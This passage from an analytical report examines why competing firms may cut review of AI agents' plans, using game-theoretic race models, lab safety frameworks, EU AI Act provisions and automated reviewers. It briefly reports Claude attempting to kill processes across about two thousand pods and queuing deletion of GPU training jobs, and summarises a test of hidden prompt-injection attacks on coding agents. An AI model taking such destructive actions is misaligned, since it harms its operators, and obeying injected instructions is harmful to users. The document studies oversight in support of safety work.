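Waghmare and Sufi saw later work disappear when a file was restored and when a database table was deleted. An agent had created the table, but somebody else had since added a row to it. In tests with text files, a program could remove the agent's edit and keep a later one if the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left the conflict unresolved if they overlapped.

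Few systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that the ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments and deletions, was rarer still. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an undo screen that clearly marks what the system cannot restore, so that users don't assume it can reverse everything.

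Harm can also happen before anyone undoes an action. A hospital might restore a patient's allergy record the morning after an agent deleted it, but a nurse could have given the patient the wrong drug during the night. Before the action, software can ask the reporter what people would be unable to put right if they reviewed it 12 hours later. If the answer includes anything serious, the action shouldn't be left for later review.

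The law may require more than this arrangement can deliver. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can override or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that this requirement assumes people can stop an agent and reverse its actions, which may be impossible in practice. After an agent takes irreversible actions, there may be no safe state to roll back to.

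The Act wouldn't stop every company from relying on later review. Its requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and many agents fall outside that category. The duties for those systems don't start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues note that even then, it's unclear whether companies using these systems will have to put in place all the oversight measures that the providers specify.

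## The pressure to cut review when competitors skip it

A company that questions its agents' plans pays for all of the reviewing, but most of the harm this prevents may be harm to other people. By the break-even rule for triage, a careful 50-cent review of a plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is worth doing if the loss would exceed about $5,600. A company that would bear only a tenth of the loss has no financial reason to review the plan unless the total loss would exceed about $56,000.

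Companies without competitors also face pressure to cut review, but competition adds to it. A company that reviews its AI systems' plans may lose customers to a faster or cheaper company that doesn't.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms sell the work of similar agents. Each earns 10 a month, and questioning the agents' plans costs 2. If one firm skips review and the other doesn't, the one that skips takes 3 in sales from its rival. Skipping also causes expected harm of 6. The firm that skips bears half of that, and outsiders bear the rest. Each firm's monthly result depends on what both of them do:

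| | Rival reviews | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 |
| Firm skips | 10 + 3 − 3 = 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

Each firm gains 2 by skipping review, whatever its rival does. So both skip and get 7 each, although each would get 8 if both reviewed. Outsiders lose a total of 6 a month.

A firm that skips review saves 2 and is better off by 3 in sales, for a total gain of 5, while bearing only 3 of the 6 in harm. It skips only because it has a rival and because others bear part of the harm. Without a rival, it would gain just 2 by skipping, so it would review. If it bore all the harm, it would review even against a rival that skipped. With these numbers, reviewing becomes the better choice only if the firm bears more than five-sixths of the harm.

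If review were free, skipping it would still gain the firm 3 in sales, which equals its share of the harm, so the firm would have no reason to prefer review. But customers leave partly because review causes delays. If a better method halved both the cost of review and the lost sales, skipping would gain the firm only 2.5, and it would review.

Firms also compete with the same rivals every month. Suppose two firms both start out reviewing, and each would stop for good if the other skipped. A firm that skips first gains 2 that month and loses 1 in every later month, so it does better to keep reviewing if it expects the competition to last more than two months after that. The threat of retaliation works only if each firm can tell whether the other is reviewing, which is hard to see from outside. It also fails if one firm can win so much that the competition ends.

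### Racing for one large prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that kind of competition, with several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

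A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any capabilities, even its own, and all *n* teams choose the same safety level. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of another team is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams settle on

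*s* = μ / (*en*)

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a precaution level of *s* = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. If the five teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and an enmity of 1:

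| Capabilities that each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team cuts safety if it knows it is weak and unlikely to win otherwise, or if it knows it is in the lead but a rival is close behind. Adding more teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that took few risks.

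*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this race. The five teams with an enmity of 1 and no information get 0.08 each on average, compared with 0.2 if they all took full precautions, so racing leaves every team worse off, as in the two-firm game. A windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to share extremely large profits, could help by reducing the advantage of winning over losing.

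In this model, the more review lowers a team's score, the more the team gains by skipping it. Halving the points that each precaution takes off a team's score has the same effect as doubling μ. For the five teams without information, this would lower the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%, as much as halving their enmity would.

### What the first model leaves out

The model has only one round, and it includes no regulator or customers who might object. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a player either pays for safety precautions or ignores them and moves faster.

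*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same game, with a chance that a team ignoring precautions is found out. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but nobody adopts the product of a team that has been found out. A team that doubles its speed by skipping precautions gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Leaving aside what the precautions cost, skipping them stops being worthwhile once the chance of being found out exceeds 25%.

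People don't necessarily calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants' appetite for risk explained only part of the unsafe behavior, which also depended on how they had started out, what their opponents did and whether they feared falling behind. They weren't running AI companies, where a board or a regulator might object, but the result suggests that firms may copy a rival's first shortcut even when the advantage is small.

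Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three AI companies. It covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Moving faster improves a company's chance of commercial leadership but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all three share.

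In the main scenario, the three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits them all, they take 69 months, and the probability is about 6%. A racing company would accept one more month of delay only if it reduced the hazard 33 times as much as the common rule requires.

If one company slows down alone, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on this research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve.

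Gan assumed that the companies would spend half their computing power on this research, then calculated how strongly they must want to win for that to be their best choice. His result therefore can't show that real companies feel this much pressure. It also depends on the probability of catastrophe. When that probability is 75%, competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, but when it is 25%, competition explains only 44%. The rest comes from the companies ignoring the risk they impose on each other.

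*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a bleaker model, in which the players race however large the catastrophe is. Ordinary investment theory predicts that they would wait, because waiting becomes more valuable as the possible losses grow, but it usually assumes that investors can lose only what they put in. A shared disaster could weaken the reason to wait. In the extreme case, where a rival's unreviewed AI will cause the disaster anyway, a firm that reviews its own AI pays for the reviewers without preventing the disaster.

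### Users who turn off the prompts

Many people give up review even without pressure from competitors. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This overstates how many have abandoned review, because it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed, which is better evidence.

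Users are also moving towards fewer approval prompts. In June 2026, the share of active command-line users who had their own rules for approving commands in advance was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Competition may have little to do with this, since approving harmless commands all day is tedious whether or not competitors do it too. Employers still have to choose between prompts that their staff avoid and another kind of check. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

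Business users with auto mode produced 25% more pull requests than those without it, which is the best available figure for the output at stake. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a team that approved every action by hand would produce 20% less than a rival using auto mode. But if adopters had already been producing 15% more, auto mode would have added only about 9%. Pull requests also vary in size and value, so counting them is an imperfect measure of output.

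Both groups in this comparison have some form of review, so the figure measures what teams gain when software does the reviewing. Anthropic gives no figure for teams that skip review completely, but they probably don't gain much more. At Gusto, the automated reviewer blocked something in only about 10% of sessions, so most sessions would have gone no faster without it.

### Developers and governments

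In versions of their safety frameworks published in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said their precautions might depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would acknowledge the change publicly. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

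These clauses concern safeguards in general, so they don't show what the companies would do about reviewing agents' plans. The reasoning is similar, though, and it has some merit. A company that keeps an expensive safeguard after its rivals drop theirs may lose its customers without making the world much safer.

If every developer reasons this way, one company's cut can spread to the others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how a company that spends less on safety improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to spend less too. The cuts could continue until even the winner gains very little.

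There is some evidence that commercial pressure already affects safety work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions several prominent safety researchers who resigned from leading AI companies in 2024. They were concerned that deployment schedules were taking precedence over safety, though the companies may see this differently.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor each company's models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on speed. He concludes that it won't slow the race in his model, because each company gains as much as before by going faster.

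The audits could still help with plan review. Firms in a repeated game can keep each other reviewing plans only if they can see which firms do, and an auditor could check. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may never learn them.

Competing governments face a similar problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between the United States and China would leave less time and money for alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

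The same paper predicts that a race would encourage secrecy, and argues that this is harmful because people need to be able to debate the risks publicly. Armstrong and colleagues, however, find that teams in their model behave more safely when they know less about each other's capabilities, though they acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. These views are easier to reconcile if information about capabilities is separated from information about precautions. Rivals need to know whether the others are reviewing, and an inspector could tell them that without revealing how capable anyone's AI is.

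### Whether competition will remove people from decisions

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act, partly because waiting for a person to decide takes time and money. If he is right, a company that has a person review every plan will lose out to competitors that skip review, even if its AI answers questions about those plans perfectly truthfully.

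Kulveit and colleagues extended this kind of worry to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces both, people could gradually lose influence without any AI seizing power. Each organization that hands over decisions to AI may be acting sensibly, because those that refuse fall behind.

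Gardhouse and colleagues argue that companies buy agents because agents can work on their own, and that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine that advantage.

Companies may also find it hard to bring human reviewers back later, because people who stop reviewing lose their skills. Mitchell and colleagues trace this concern to 1983, when Bainbridge called it an irony of automation.

One reply is that companies want review to protect themselves, because agents make expensive mistakes. Anthropic reports that during a long session in its own offices, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic would have borne nearly all of the loss, so it had a strong reason to check regardless of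 competition.

This reply works best when the company using the agent bears the harm. An agent that deletes the company's training jobs costs it money, while one that leaks a stranger's medical records may cost it very little. Companies under competitive pressure will therefore probably cut review of harm to outsiders first.

Customers may also insist on review. Suppose customers in the two-firm game abandon a firm for a month if they discover that it skips review. A firm then no longer gains by skipping once the chance of discovery exceeds about 15% if its rival reviews, or 20% if its rival also skips. These thresholds are fairly low, but customers usually can't tell from the finished work whether anybody questioned the plan behind it.

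Published tests can help buyers compare the safety of AI systems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks on coding agents, ten times each, using malicious instructions hidden in material the agents read. None succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without a reviewer and about 6% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, the attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. But the comparison shows that companies do compete on safety when they think buyers care. Buyers had reason to care about these attacks, which would have harmed the user.

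These replies are good reasons to expect companies to keep some kind of review, but much weaker reasons to expect people to do the reviewing. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, so even a company that wants to avoid expensive mistakes might well replace its human reviewers. People would still decide which questions to ask and which answers to accept. Competition might eventually remove them from that work as well, depending on how much better AI becomes at it.

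### Making firms pay for the harm

The most direct remedy in the two-firm game is liability. If the law made each firm pay for all the harm it caused, its best choice would change from skipping review to doing it.

Firms can't always pay for the harm they cause. An expected harm of 6 could be a 1% chance of a harm of 600. A firm that can pay at most 100 before going bankrupt then faces an expected bill of 1, even if it is legally liable for all the harm. It gains 5 by skipping review, so it skips. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged lower premiums to firms that review, but a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to sue or to pay damages.

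Liability also depends on proof. Someone harmed by an agent's action has to find out which company ran the agent, and perhaps show that questioning the plan would have revealed the danger. A truthful reporter could make this easier if the company had to keep the answers. But some companies might then avoid asking questions whose answers could be used against them.

### Requiring everyone to review

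A legal duty to review would remove the advantage of skipping if regulators enforced it. In the two-firm game, each firm gains 2 a month by skipping review, so the expected fine has to be more than 2. If inspectors have a 10% chance of catching a firm that skips, the fine has to be more than 20, or two months' earnings.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, comes closest to such a duty. The Act also applies to companies outside Europe that sell their systems there, so a foreign rival couldn't avoid the duty in that market.

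But most of the duty falls on the company that provides the system. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, companies that use the system have to monitor it, suspend it if certain risks arise, and assign competent people to oversee it. Yet the company using the system usually pays the reviewers and loses time while plans wait, so it has the strongest reason to skip review.

Providers can also influence whether the duty applies to them, because they usually classify their own systems. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. A provider under pressure from competitors has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in its own favor. Since the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, a company may now be paying for this kind of oversight while its rivals can skip it.

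Even a duty to review that applied to everyone might produce poor review. A company could hire someone to approve everything and call that human oversight. Requiring companies to put certain standing questions to the reporter and keep the answers would be more useful. An inspector could then check the records, and a rival could gain little by pretending to comply.

Companies could also agree among themselves to review agents' plans. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise competition law concerns. He thinks the law should distinguish agreements on safety standards from agreements on prices or output. An agreement to ask every agent whether its plan will harm outsiders looks much more like a safety standard, although it could also slow everyone's work.

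### Making review cheap enough to keep

Cheap review makes all of these remedies easier, because a company gains less by skipping it. In the running example, having people question all 3,000 plans an hour costs $1,500 an hour at $60 per reviewer-hour, while combining triage with random sampling costs about $160 an hour.

The combined scheme also reduces the delay. A job of 20 two-minute plans takes 40 minutes without review, and thirty seconds of questions about each plan add ten minutes, or 25%. Under the combined scheme, people question about 4% of the plans, and the average job takes about a minute longer than it would without review. If two otherwise equal companies share a market in proportion to their speed, one that skips review gets 56% of the market against a rival that has people question every plan, and 51% against a rival that uses the combined scheme.

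These figures assume that a reviewer is free whenever a plan needs one. If each plan has an independent 4% chance of needing human review, about 55% of 20-plan jobs stop at least once, and one that stops at night might wait until morning. A company that wants its agents to work overnight would have to pay for a night shift or accept the delay, while a rival that skips review would avoid both.

Free automated reviewers such as auto mode reduce the cost further. According to Anthropic, auto mode also sets aside users' very broad rules, such as one that allows any command run through Python. Someone who had approved almost everything in advance therefore gets some review again without doing it themselves.

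If many companies used the same reviewer, none of them would gain an advantage by paying less for review, but they would all miss the same bad plans. Suppliers of reviewers also compete for users, who tend to dislike being stopped. A supplier could make its reviewer more popular by having it block fewer plans, and most users would notice that they were interrupted less often long before they noticed the extra risk.

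Companies may also use better safety methods to take more risks. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. A company with a truthful reporter might give its agents more dangerous work because it trusts the review.

Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive for risky behavior even if people can't understand the most useful AI systems. They think getting AI systems to answer honestly would make humanity significantly more likely to survive if AI progress is fast or the response to it is uncoordinated. They call this ARC's plan A.

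In the two-firm game, a firm reviews without an agreement or law if the cost of review and the lost sales together are less than its own share of the harm. A firm that bears half the harm can afford to lose up to 3, or 30% of its earnings. If it bears only a tenth, the limit is 0.6, or 6%. Cheap questioning could plausibly stay within the first limit and perhaps the second. But if nearly all the harm would fall on outsiders, almost any cost is too high for a firm that cares only about its earnings, so someone else has to give it a reason to question its AI systems.
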